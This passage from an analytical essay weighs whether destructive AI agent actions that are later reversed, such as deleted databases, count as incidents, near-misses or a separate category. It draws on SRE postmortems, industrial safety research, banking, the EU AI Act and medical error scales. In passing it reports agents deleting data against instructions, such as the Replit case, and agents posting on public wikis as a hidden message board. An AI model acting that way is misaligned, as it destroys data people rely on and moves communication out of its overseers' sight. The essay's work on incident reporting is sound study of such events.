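A rollback by an engineer is a trigger, since the chapter's first example of intervention is a "release rollback", which means returning a service to an earlier version of its software. The chapter doesn't mention restoring a database, but an on-call engineer who does so has intervened in much the same way. Unlike the two triggers based on time, data loss and intervention have no threshold, so an outage too short to meet the downtime threshold can still require a postmortem because an engineer had to step in. The intervention trigger would not apply if the system restored itself, as the shop's did at 3 a.m.

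The chapter also describes a Google engineer who released a change that took down a critical service. The engineer rolled it back immediately, and the outage lasted four minutes. Colleagues rewarded the engineer with two bonuses, and thousands of employees applauded at a company meeting. Google still calls the event an incident. This is a good answer to the worry that the label punishes people who recover quickly, at least in organisations that use reviews to learn rather than to assign blame.

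In a second chapter of the same name, Google examines a failure that more closely resembles a destructive action by an agent. Google uses automated software to erase the disks of machines it is retiring. Because of a bug and inadequate limits on the software's speed, thousands of servers carrying live traffic went offline at once. They were proxy and cache machines, which mainly pass on data or hold temporary copies of it, so the data on them was probably replaceable. Google wrote a postmortem anyway, which suggests the interruption mattered more than whether another copy existed.

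A company's internal practice is weaker evidence than a legal definition. Google wants to learn from failures, and an unnecessary postmortem takes only some engineers' time. Teams also have some freedom to set their own triggers for postmortems. But Google's engineers have dealt with many rollbacks, and they still think a successful one can be worth reviewing.

### The problem of trivial reversals

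The main objection to calling these actions incidents is that the definition would cover far too much. Coding agents constantly make changes and undo them. For example, an agent rewrites a file, runs the tests, and restores the old version when they fail. On a very literal reading of NIS2 or the US statute, the rewrite impaired the stored file's integrity, even though the file was wrong for only a few seconds.

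Suppose a company runs 50 coding agents, each agent reverts 40 edits per working day, and the company records every reversal. That makes 2,000 entries a day, or about 500,000 a year. If the agents also wiped ten live databases that year, only about one entry in 50,000 would concern a wiped database. Staff would stop reading the record, and soon they would probably stop adding to it.

Even far fewer events can be too many for people to investigate. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends that engineers receive at most two events per 8-to-12-hour on-call shift. If they regularly receive more, they can't investigate problems thoroughly and are too overwhelmed to learn from them.

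US prosecutors once defended something close to the literal reading in court. Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?* (2018) describes the trial of a Mr. Zeng, a former employee of a video game company who had erased a work laptop before returning it. The prosecution argued that any intentional deletion was "damage", even if it was not permanent or the information had no value to the company. Judge James Donato asked the government's lawyer whether it made her "queasy" that an employee could commit a felony by erasing files in a bad mood. Donato acquitted Zeng in December 2017 but gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the breadth of the argument decided the case. A felony conviction is far worse than an entry in a database, so a reporting scheme can use a broader definition than a criminal law can, although a definition that covers every deletion is of little use for either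 purpose.

### A floor based on reliance

Defenders of the incident position can reply that it needs a minimum threshold, below which a reversed action doesn't count. The existing rules all have something similar. Controllers need not notify the authority of low-risk breaches, and NIS2 requires reports only for significant incidents. A victim who sues under the US statute over financial loss must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Google's triggers include thresholds for downtime and resolution time.

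Most of these floors limit what an organisation has to do about an event without changing whether it counts as an incident. They keep regulators from receiving too many reports, but they don't keep minor events out of the organisation's own record. A controller, for example, has to document even a breach that it doesn't have to report. To keep the 500,000 reverted edits out of the record, the floor has to be part of the definition of "incident".

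A floor based on money would be easy to state, but people often don't know what an event cost until weeks later. It would also favour large organisations' problems over small ones', since $5,000 is trivial for a bank and perhaps a month's profit for a small shop. A floor based on time would ignore how important the lost service or data was, since four minutes without an emergency phone line can matter more than a week without an archive of old newsletters.

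A better minimum threshold for an incident is whether the action reached a system that people were relying on. This follows directly from the argument for calling these actions incidents, which is that the harm consists of losing something one relied on. It can usually be checked on the day of the action. It also correctly excludes planned maintenance, because people who know that a system will be down on Sunday night can arrange not to need it.

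The first case, a reverted code edit, can fall above or below the floor. Suppose an agent changes how a shop's website calculates delivery charges, working on a private copy of the code. A test fails, and the agent restores the old version. The edit is below the floor because no customer used the new code. If the shop's systems published each change automatically, customers might see the wrong charges for six minutes before an engineer rolled the change back. The same edit would then be above the floor because it reached customers. Almost all of the 500,000 reversals would happen in private copies, so the floor would exclude them.

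Wiping a test database will usually be too minor to count as an incident as well. If the database contains made-up customer records and a script can rebuild it in two minutes, nobody has lost anything they relied on. Staff may still want to record the event as a hazard, since an agent that empties a test database against instructions might do the same to a live one.

Deleting a database can be above the floor even if the database is labeled "test", though. Suppose ten testers have spent three weeks entering difficult cases by hand, and an agent deletes them. Staff restore the cases from a backup, but the testers lose an afternoon and the company delays a release. The testers relied on that database, so its deletion was above the floor. If the label were decisive, a company could report fewer incidents by calling many of its systems test systems. On Replit in July 2025, the label would not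 have helped classify the deletion, because the same database was used for both testing and production.

Wiping a live database normally counts as an incident, even if staff restore it within the hour. Until then, customers can't place orders or employees can't look them up, and the restore comes too late to prevent that. The number of people who relied on the database doesn't matter. Wiping the data of an unfinished app with one user can be an incident if that user needed the data, although the severity will usually be low.

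The 3 a.m. deletion is the hardest case for this floor. The shop relied on its database in that it would have been in serious trouble by Monday morning without it, but nobody needed the database during the ten minutes it was gone. The deletion was an incident if reliance means general dependence, but it falls below the floor if reliance means that a person, or a program acting for someone, needed the system while it was down.

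The narrower meaning is better because the case for calling recovered actions incidents depends on people having gone without something, and here nobody did. The narrower meaning also fits the most natural reading of the OECD definitions. It excludes some deletions of live data that NIS2 would probably count as incidents, but harm is hardest to find in those cases. It also requires the shop to check its logs before calling the deletion a near-miss, in case another program used the empty database.

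## The case for calling it a near-miss

The furniture shop's 3 a.m. deletion was probably a near-miss because an automatic check restored the database before anyone needed it. Defenders of the near-miss label think similar reasoning applies to most destructive actions that are later undone. They judge an event by its final outcome and count recovery after the action as a safeguard.

A trapeze artist who slips and lands in the net has still fallen, but most people would call it a near-miss because the net prevented an injury. On this view, a good backup can do the same for data by coming between the deletion and the harm. A restored database is therefore different from a cyclist's broken arm that has healed, because the arm broke before anyone could treat it.

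The argument is most persuasive for businesses that prepared equally well in different ways. Suppose a bakery and a florist each spend $3,000 a year to protect their order databases from their AI agents. The bakery pays for software that holds every deletion until a manager approves it. The florist pays for a service that notices missing data and restores it within four minutes. Both agents then try to delete all the orders. The bakery's manager rejects the deletion, and the florist's service restores the deleted orders. Both businesses keep all their orders because of safeguards they had bought in advance, so it seems arbitrary to record an incident for the florist and a near-miss for the bakery. The florist may even have made the better choice, since its agent can make hundreds of legitimate deletions a year without waiting for a manager.

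Defenders of the incident label can reply that a customer might have needed an order during those four minutes. If so, the restore came too late to prevent harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone was harmed before the restore, a question industrial safety researchers were studying long before AI agents existed.

### Van der Schaaf's recovery model

Tjerk van der Schaaf, a safety researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied how chemical plants can learn from events that almost became accidents. In his model, an event begins with a technical, human or organisational failure that creates a dangerous situation. If the plant's defences deal with it, operations return to normal. If they don't, an accident starts to develop. The event is a near-miss if someone still corrects the problem in time. Otherwise it becomes an accident.

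In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse define near-misses as situations that could have ended in an accident "if there had been no timely and effective recovery". Accidents have negative outcomes, such as damage or injury. They use "incident" as an umbrella term for accidents, near-misses and dangerous situations. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical technology, also treats a near-miss as a kind of incident, one that results in no harm. Under these definitions, a destructive action that is undone can be both an incident and a near-miss, so some of the dispute is only about words, though people still have to decide whether harm occurred.

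The model distinguishes two kinds of event that the OECD would class together as hazards. If a permission system refuses an agent's command, a defence has worked and operations return to normal, and the event may not even qualify as a near-miss. If the agent empties a table and an engineer restores it before anyone needs it, recovery has worked, and under the model this is the standard example of a near-miss.

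The model also explains why near-misses are worth studying. In Drupsteen's (2013) summary, accidents and near-misses have similar causes, and which one occurs depends only on whether defences and recovery are present. An agent that wipes a live table has the same flaw whether or not a copy exists, so engineers can learn as much about the agent from a deletion they reversed in time as from a permanent loss.

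But the recovery has to be timely. Kanse's thesis, *Recovery uncovered*, draws on five studies in the chemical process industry and concerns what people can do after a failure "but before this leads to negative consequences". In the recoveries it describes, detection always came first, but explanation and countermeasures did not always follow. If a shop restores its orders after customers have bought elsewhere, some of the consequences have already happened. Under the model, that is a small accident and a successful repair. In the Replit case, Lemkin reportedly discovered the deletion because a batch job failed, so at least one minor consequence came before detection.

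In practice, van der Schaaf and Kanse seem to have been less strict, counting some events with minor consequences as successful recoveries. They describe a Dutch chemical plant with 200 employees, where staff had been reporting near-misses for about seven years and filed around two reports a day. A reanalysis covered 50 of these reports, all about failures from which people had recovered. The paper calls such failures "completely inconsequential", yet 20 of the 50 events led to minor repair costs, six to a minor delay, four to minor environmental consequences and one to a minor effect on someone's health.

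This is the paper's best support for applying the near-miss label to a deletion that took someone an evening to repair. But in a chemical plant, the avoided accident might have been an explosion, so the bill for a new valve hardly matters. When an agent deletes a shop's orders, a day of downtime and a contractor's fee may be a large part of the harm that a permanent loss would have caused. The allowance for minor harm is therefore a much weaker reason to call the shop's deletion a near-miss.

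### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Banks also use "near-miss" for some errors that took effect before the bank reversed them. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported the best-known recent case, an April 2024 mistake at Citigroup, in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*.

In mid-March of that year, a check for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete the zeros but didn't, and a second employee who reviewed the transaction missed the error. The bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. A third employee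 noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

Citigroup disclosed the event as a "near miss" to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of its regulators, according to a person with knowledge of the matter. Citigroup told the newspaper that there was "no impact to the bank or our client".

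The case resembles a recovered action in the most important respect, because the credit took effect in the bank's ledger, stayed there for hours and needed a second entry to offset it. If a near-miss had to be stopped before it took effect, this case wouldn't qualify.

The reports give different reasons for the label, though. Fortune (2025) explains that Citigroup's credit was a near-miss because no money left the bank. Gandel and Franklin describe near-misses more broadly, as cases where a bank processes the wrong amount but is "ultimately able to recover the funds". Under the broader description, the agent's double payment of the $5,000 invoice would be a near-miss once the supplier returned the extra money, even if the payer's rent had bounced. Under Fortune's explanation it wouldn't be, because the money left the payer's account. Citigroup's credit fits both, so it supports the label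 only for cases where no money left.

According to a spokesperson's statement quoted in CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed", and the bank also had preventative controls that would have stopped any funds from leaving. If that is right, the reversal corrected the ledger, but Citigroup would have avoided a ruinous loss without it. In an earlier mistake, money did leave the bank when Citigroup sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. That error led to large fines, regulatory orders and the departure of Citigroup's chief executive.

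The bank itself called the event a "near miss", and it had reasons to prefer a mild term. In 2024 the same two regulators fined it $136 million for failing to correct problems in risk control and data management. Neither the Financial Times nor CBS News reports whether the regulators accepted the label.

People made this error, not an AI agent, and none of these reports describes a bank reversing an agent's payment, so the case can only suggest how a bank might classify such a payment. An agent told to use that back-up screen could easily make the same mistake, and there seems to be little reason for the label to depend on whether a person or an agent forgot to delete the zeros.

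### Credit for recovery as an incentive

A more practical argument for the near-miss label is that it gives companies more reason to invest in recovery and report deletions. Companies have to pay to store copies, practise restoring them and keep somebody on call. If a deletion counts as one incident whether the company restores the data in five minutes or never, that spending doesn't improve its record. Regulators and customers who compare companies by incident count couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one. A company would also have less reason to report a deletion that nobody outside had noticed, since the report would only make its record look worse.

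The point about spending is weak for companies that would bear the loss themselves. A shop that needs its database to deliver orders will pay for a backup regardless of what others call a restored deletion. The incentive matters more for companies that hold other people's data, since much of the loss would fall on those people, but these are also the cases where a near-miss label can be most misleading.

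Suppose an agent at a booking platform deletes the calendars of 300 hair salons at 9:00 on a Saturday, and the platform restores them all by 15:00. The platform pays an engineer $600 for the extra work. The salons don't know who is coming or when they have a free chair, so they turn people away and lose an average of $150 each, or $45,000 in total. Labeling this a "near-miss" in the platform's record would hide the customers' losses, which were 75 times the platform's own. The label might still seem fair to the platform, because every calendar came back and its own cost was small. Citigroup's statement that its client was unaffected is plausible for a ledger entry that the bank corrected within hours, but a similar statement from the booking platform would be false.

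The label can also reduce what outsiders learn. Gandel and Franklin note that US banks don't have to report near-misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public data exists on how often they happen. An internal Citigroup report counted ten near-misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. Former regulators and bank risk managers said that near-misses above $1 billion were unusual in the industry. The figures are therefore useful for judging Citigroup, but the public had them only because journalists obtained the report.

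Under existing rules, calling an event a near-miss tends to mean that nobody outside the company finds out about it. A scheme could avoid this by requiring companies to report near-misses as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the level of risk materialisation (roughly, how far a danger had turned into harm) and the enforcement of reporting as separate choices in designing a scheme.

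The rest of the incentive argument is that people report more openly if a successful recovery doesn't count against them. Van der Schaaf and Kanse tested something close to this at the Dutch plant. The plant had a reporting system explicitly for near-misses and guaranteed that nobody would be punished for a report, but the researchers found very few reports from operators about recovering from their own errors. They asked the 24 operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days, and 21 took part.

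The operators recorded 33 recoveries from their own errors and said they would have reported only three of them to the plant's system. For 25 of the others they gave reasons, such as that there was nothing to learn, that the system wasn't meant for such events, or that they had fully recovered and nothing remained to report. No one mentioned fear or shame, although some of the plant's managers and safety staff had expected it. On average, the operators judged that without recovery the consequences would have been as serious as those of the events people normally reported.

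The study was small, and the operators of a plant with a good safety culture may not behave like a company worried about its reputation. Still, it counts against the incentive argument. These operators already had a near-miss label and protection from punishment, and they kept quiet because the recovery had worked. Van der Schaaf and Kanse hoped that the plant would not adopt an attitude of "all's well that ends well". A label based on how an event ends could encourage that attitude.

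Evidence from healthcare supports the same conclusion. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite a 2002 study by Lawton and Parker, who found that health professionals were more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient, and that near-misses were likely to go unreported. Woodier, in a doctoral thesis on patient safety, finds that healthcare organisations concentrate on incidents and give limited attention to near-misses. Other safety-critical industries manage near-misses more systematically, but Woodier finds limited evidence that learning from near-misses has made those industries safer.

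Whether people report seems to depend on how an organisation treats those who do. Van der Schaaf and Kanse list five factors from the psychologist James Reason that encourage reporting: protection from discipline, confidentiality, separation of the regulator from the people who analyse reports, useful feedback and an easy form. None of them depends on calling the event a near-miss. An organisation can call a recovered action an incident and still reward the person who reversed it, as Google did with the engineer whose rollback ended an outage after four minutes.

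### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains a rule that seems to favour the near-miss label. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's incident or malfunction counts as a *serious incident* if it results, even indirectly, in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
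- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disruption that the operator can reverse does not meet the infrastructure test.

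The Act doesn't define "irreversible", so the European Commission proposed a reading in September 2025. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists several signs of an irreversible disruption. Most are physical, such as contaminated soil or a power substation that would take years to replace. For AI agents, the most relevant sign is the loss or corruption of essential records "that cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed". The Commission's examples are patient data, civil registries and financial transactions.

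On this reading, a disruption is reversible if people can get back what they lost, however long they went without it. The Commission had little choice, because nobody can give back nine hours without electricity. If lost time counted, every disruption would be irreversible, and the word wouldn't distinguish one from another. The phrase "or reconstructed" also means a backup isn't essential. A hospital that rebuilt its patient records from paper would have reversed the loss, provided the result was reliable. If the provider can't tell by the two-day deadline whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

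So the draft does give weight to where the event ends, as defenders of the near-miss label recommend. But it uses the ending only to decide whether a disruption was serious enough to report. Suppose a water company uses a high-risk AI agent to help run its pumps, and the agent deletes the records that control them. The same deletion could turn out in four ways:

| What happens | Serious incident under the infrastructure heading? | Under NIS2 | In van der Schaaf's model |
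|---|---|---|---|
| A permission system refuses the deletion | No | Near miss | Return to normal |
| Engineers restore the records before any pump stops | No | Probably an incident | Near-miss |
| 40,000 homes lose water for nine hours, until engineers restore the records | No, because it was reversible | Incident | Accident |
| Nobody can restore or reconstruct the records, and the supply stays badly disrupted | Yes | Incident | Accident |

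The AI Act's test separates irreversible disruption from everything else, so the result is the same for the refused command and for the nine hours that 40,000 homes went without water. The test therefore groups narrow escapes with failures that did real harm, such as the outage.

The Commission's comparison with NIS2 supports this. Under the draft, an incident reported under NIS2 for severely disrupting services is also a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it, "provided that the disruption is irreversible". A disruption that engineers reverse is therefore still a reportable incident under NIS2 but not a serious incident under the AI Act. The draft also gives "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction. This is weaker evidence, because the Act uses "incident or malfunction" for the failure that leads to harm, not for the harm itself.

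Reversibility matters less under the Act's other headings. The Commission's examples of serious harm to health include a temporary impairment of a bodily function, so restoring a hospital's records would not cancel an injury a patient suffered while the records were missing. For property damage, the draft lists permanence alongside the cost of repair and the effects on related operations, so a full restoration would count in the provider's favour but wouldn't by itself decide whether the harm was serious.

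As of July 2026, the Commission had not published a final version of the draft guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The reading of "irreversible" could therefore change, although the word itself is in the Act.

The reporting duty in Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it in effect covers no systems until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. The EU postponed those rules that summer, though not Article 73 itself, and the law firm Pinsent Masons accordingly lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays the classification rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which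 made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. Even after 2027, an ordinary coding or bookkeeping agent will probably not be high-risk, so most recovered actions will stay outside Article 73.

A separate duty under Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, on which many agents run, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report should also include any related patterns the provider has found, such as data on near-misses. Near-misses here are background information about a serious incident, and the term does not cover every event that falls short of one.

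An event below the "serious" line can easily stay out of public view. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents wrote to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026, after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported that company officials had known for weeks. Hennis argues that the Act would not have required disclosure, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and posts on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. The nine hours without water would probably not have to be reported under the Act either if nobody's health suffered and the damage to property was minor, even though every affected household would know something had gone wrong.

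## The case for a third category with two severity grades

Classifying a recovered action as either an incident or a near-miss loses information. If it counts as an incident, a deletion that disrupted one shop for an afternoon goes on the same list as a deletion that put another shop out of business. Calling it a near-miss groups it with commands that a permission system refused. The alternative is a separate category for recovered actions, with two severity grades for each. *Actual severity* measures the harm that occurred, and *potential severity* measures the harm that would have occurred if recovery had failed.

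Suppose an agent at a café deletes the customers' loyalty points, and an agent at a regional blood bank deletes the donor records. Staff at both places restore everything within an hour and only have to ask a few callers to ring back. The actual severity is the same. But losing the loyalty points for good would have annoyed some customers, while losing the donor records could have left hospitals short of blood. With only one label per event, a regulator looking for agents that nearly did grave damage couldn't tell the two apart. Grading only the potential harm would mislead people into thinking the blood bank had suffered a disaster.

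For the furniture shop, the entries might look like this (the grades are only illustrative):

| What happens to the shop's orders | Category | Actual severity | Potential severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission system refuses the deletion | Blocked | None | Moderate |
| An automatic check restores them at 3:10 a.m. | Recovered | None | Moderate |
| Staff restore them after a day of lost sales | Recovered | Minor | Moderate |
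| Staff restore all but 60 of them | Recovered | Minor | Moderate |
| Nobody can restore them | Not recovered | Moderate | Moderate |

The refused command and the 3 a.m. deletion have identical grades, so only the category separates them. An engineer would want to know the difference, because a safeguard stopped the first agent, while the second carried out its deletion and the shop had to rely on recovery. The day of lost sales and the 60 missing orders have the same entries in every column, so the register would also need to record the *residual loss*, meaning what remains lost or spent after recovery.

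A simpler design would keep the two existing labels and add a yes-or-no field for whether someone reversed the action. Together with the two grades, this field would record the same information as a third category. A separate category mainly changes the headline counts, which are what most people read. A company could abuse this by advertising "no incidents and 14 recovered actions" even if one of the 14 was the booking platform's deletion that cost 300 hair salons $45,000. To prevent this, the register would have to publish actual severity next to the count.

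The grades would also let people translate entries into the OECD's terms. If actual severity covers only the harms that the OECD lists, a recovered action with an actual severity above "none" is an AI incident, and one with an actual severity of "none" is a near-miss if harm was plausible.

### The World Health Organization's terms

Hospitals also have to classify errors that reach a patient but do no harm. WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) set out to harmonise the terms they use, although WHO says the framework is not itself a classification. In the definitions, as reproduced by the Qatari hospital group Hamad Medical Corporation, a near miss is "an incident that did not reach the patient", and a no-harm incident is one that "reached a patient, but no discernable harm resulted". If a patient swallows the wrong pill and suffers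 no apparent harm, that is a no-harm incident, not a near miss. Van der Schaaf, by contrast, counts a timely recovery as a near-miss.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, draws the line in the same place. In an example from its *Patient Safety Definitions*, a nurse who discovers a dispensing error while preparing to give a drug has found a near miss. If the nurse hands over the wrong drug and the patient recognises it and refuses it, an incident has occurred. Unlike IHI, however, the WHO treats a near miss as a kind of incident.

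The WHO's terms also include the *mitigating factor*, an action or circumstance that prevents an incident from harming a patient or reduces the harm. Restoring a database from a backup fits this description well. Because the mitigating factor is a separate term, a hospital can record what limited the harm and still record that the error reached the patient.

These terms support a third category only for recovered actions that harmed nobody. A patient who is ill for a week and then gets well has still had a harmful incident. The table above goes further than the medical model by putting every recovered action in one category, and it relies on the actual severity grade to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

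### The medication error index

US hospitals have a more detailed scale for medication errors, with nine categories. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) saw the need for a standard scale in 1996 and revised its index in October 2022. The right-hand column below gives rough counterparts for an agent's deletion.

| Category | Medication error | Deletion by an agent |
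|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The agent can delete live orders without approval |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | A permission system refuses the command |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | The agent deletes one of two live copies, and customers keep using the other |
| D | It reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent harm | Staff restore every order before anyone needs one |
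| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | Staff restore every order after a day of lost sales |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one | No close counterpart |
| G | Permanent harm | 60 orders never come back, and customers lose money |
| H | The patient required intervention to sustain life | No close counterpart for a shop |
| I | Death | No close counterpart for a shop |

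Category D is the most important for recovered actions. NCC MERP (2022) groups B, C and D as "Error, No Harm" and E to H as "Error, Harm". An error that needed "intervention to preclude harm" therefore counts as harmless if the intervention came in time. D also covers cases where staff only had to check for harm. If an engineer spends an hour comparing a restored database with the sales records and finds nothing missing, that check is like monitoring a patient who turns out to be fine.

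A partly recovered deletion could fit several categories. If the 60 missing orders were real and customers lost money, it is closest to G. If they were test entries nobody wanted, D fits better, because the index grades harm to the patient, not whether everything was restored.

The index grades only the outcome. An overdose that an antidote stopped just in time and a mild drug that required one blood test could both be in category D. Researchers who want to know how bad an error could have been have to add a second grade. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals used categories C to I to grade each prescribing error as if it had reached the patient, without knowing what had happened to the child, which is very close to grading potential severity.

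### Who the patient is when the error is a deletion

A medication error usually affects one patient, and it is usually clear when the error reaches that person. When an agent deletes data, it is not obvious whether the equivalent of the patient is the live database or the people who depend on it.

The medical sources can be read to put the 3 a.m. deletion in either D or B. IHI counts the refused pill as an incident even though the patient never took the drug, which suggests that an error can reach its target before it affects anyone. On that reading, the deletion reached its target when the orders vanished from the live database, and it belongs in D. But NCC MERP also specifies that an error of omission, such as a dose nobody gives, does reach the patient. A deletion is a lot like an omission because it harms people by withholding something they need. A missed dose matters only once it is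 due, so one could argue that a deletion reaches people only when somebody asks for the data. Nobody asked at 3 a.m., which would put the deletion in B with the refused command.

Treating the live database as the patient is more practical for a register, because the database's log normally shows when the deletion took effect, whereas finding out who needed the data may take days. The actual severity grade can then record whether anyone went without the data.

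A deletion can also affect many parties differently, as with the booking platform and the salons, so the actual severity grade must cover everyone affected, including people outside the organisation that files the report.

The difference between temporary and permanent harm is also less clear for software. In medicine, the damage and the recovery both happen in the patient's body. After its day of downtime, the furniture shop has its data back but is still out $3,500. The event belongs in category E if "temporary" refers to the data loss and in G if it refers to the shop's finances. A scheme for software would have to state which of these "temporary" refers to.

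### Schemes that merge harm with near harm

Some registers of AI incidents do the opposite of what the third position recommends, giving the same severity level to harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred. One example is the taxonomy that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Most of the taxonomy's severity levels, as listed in the database's *CSETv0*, cover both kinds of harm. "Moderate" harm, for instance, includes events that materially affected somebody's financial interests and events that nearly did. If an agent wiped a retailer's database, the event could be rated moderate whether the retailer lost the data permanently or restored it in five minutes.

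The taxonomy had a separate field for whether harm occurred, so a reader could often tell the two apart. But a recovered action may have caused a little harm and nearly caused a lot, and one severity grade can't express both.

Merging the two severity grades into one has a practical defence. The field on whether harm occurred is marked "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44, while the severity field is unclear or unknown for only 16. Apparently, the annotators could often judge roughly how serious an event was even when they could not tell whether the harm had happened. If the taxonomy had required two grades, many of those grades might have been left blank.

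CSET's second taxonomy is more careful about this. Annotators had to say whether tangible harm had occurred, was imminent, or was possible but not imminent, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. But the taxonomy has no field for recording whether anyone reversed the harm. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped, a year before the Replit deletion.

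MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model to grade incidents from the same database on a five-level scale for each of 13 kinds of harm. The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. A deletion that cost a shop $50 and one that cost it nothing could therefore have the same grade, which wouldn't show how much the shop would have lost if recovery had failed.

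*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also includes near harms, defining an AI incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. One database field lists the "harmed or nearly harmed parties", so a reader can't tell from that field alone whether the salons lost money or only came close.

An event counts as near harm only if something external prevented the harm, rather than a built-in safeguard working as designed. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't. The OECD's 2023 draft has a similar condition about safety measures. By analogy, a deletion that a platform's own automatic restore reversed without harm might not qualify for the database, while a deletion that an outside engineer happened to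 notice would qualify.

The line is harder to draw than the robot examples suggest. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include databases, human operators and organisational workflows, so a company's nightly backup and the engineer who restores it could both be part of the system.

Repairing harm later doesn't change the fact that it occurred. The guide lists restoring an account and paying a refund as examples of responses to an incident, and editors can add a response without changing what the incident covers. A court filing may still qualify as an incident after someone corrects it. Routine downtime qualifies only if it has a documented consequence, such as material financial loss. The furniture shop's $3,500 day would probably qualify, but the day every customer came back probably would not.

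### What recent proposals would record about a reversal

Proposals for better incident reports have concentrated on why agents fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how it handled the task. To find the cause, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with access to a user's computer changed the system so badly that the computer became unusable. The recommended information could explain why the agent did this, but it doesn't include whether the owner got the computer working again.

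Ezell and colleagues come close with one item: they want developers to keep details of a tool's state "before, during, and after" the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For a deletion, these records would show a full table, then an empty one. They would show the restoration only if someone recorded the table's state again afterwards, perhaps a day later.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a CSET report on mandatory reporting, come closer still. They separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together, and propose several fields that are useful for a recovered action:

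- *remediability*, the ability to restore those affected to a situation at least as good as before;
- how long those affected experienced the harm;
- the safeguards that already existed;
- what the organisation did in response.

Remediability is a demanding test because it concerns people rather than data. The shop that recovered its whole database but lost $3,500 has not returned to its earlier position. But remediability covers only whether someone could put things right, so whether anyone did would have to be recorded under the response. Dixon and Frase also have only one field for severity level, which describes how acutely the harm affected people, so a near miss has no obvious grade. They leave designing a severity scale to later work, as CSET did in its 2023 harm framework.

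*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists levels of risk materialisation from hazards through near misses to harm events, with no level for harm that someone reversed. Its opening list of high-profile harms includes an AI system that "accidentally deleted all of a company's code". This is probably the Replit deletion, although Replit's agent deleted data and Lemkin got it back. A passing mention in an introduction isn't a considered classification, but it illustrates how easily writers can omit a recovery when nothing prompts them to include it.

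None of these proposals has a dedicated field for whether someone reversed the action, or separate grades for actual and potential severity.

### Agreement among classifiers

With finer categories, people are more likely to disagree about how to classify an event. The OECD's experts merged near-misses with hazards for a similar reason. If two people would file the same deletion differently, statistics based on their entries are unreliable.

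Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people agree on 80% of events and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

The medication index does about that well. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a medication error reporting system classified 27 scenarios. Kappa was 0.61 with all nine categories and 0.74 after the researchers merged them into six. Guiding users with a paper or computer-based algorithm made no difference. The result fits the objection, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.41 to 0.81 for nine categories and 0.56 to 0.90 for six. Merging categories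 also can't reduce the share of identical answers, so some improvement was to be expected.

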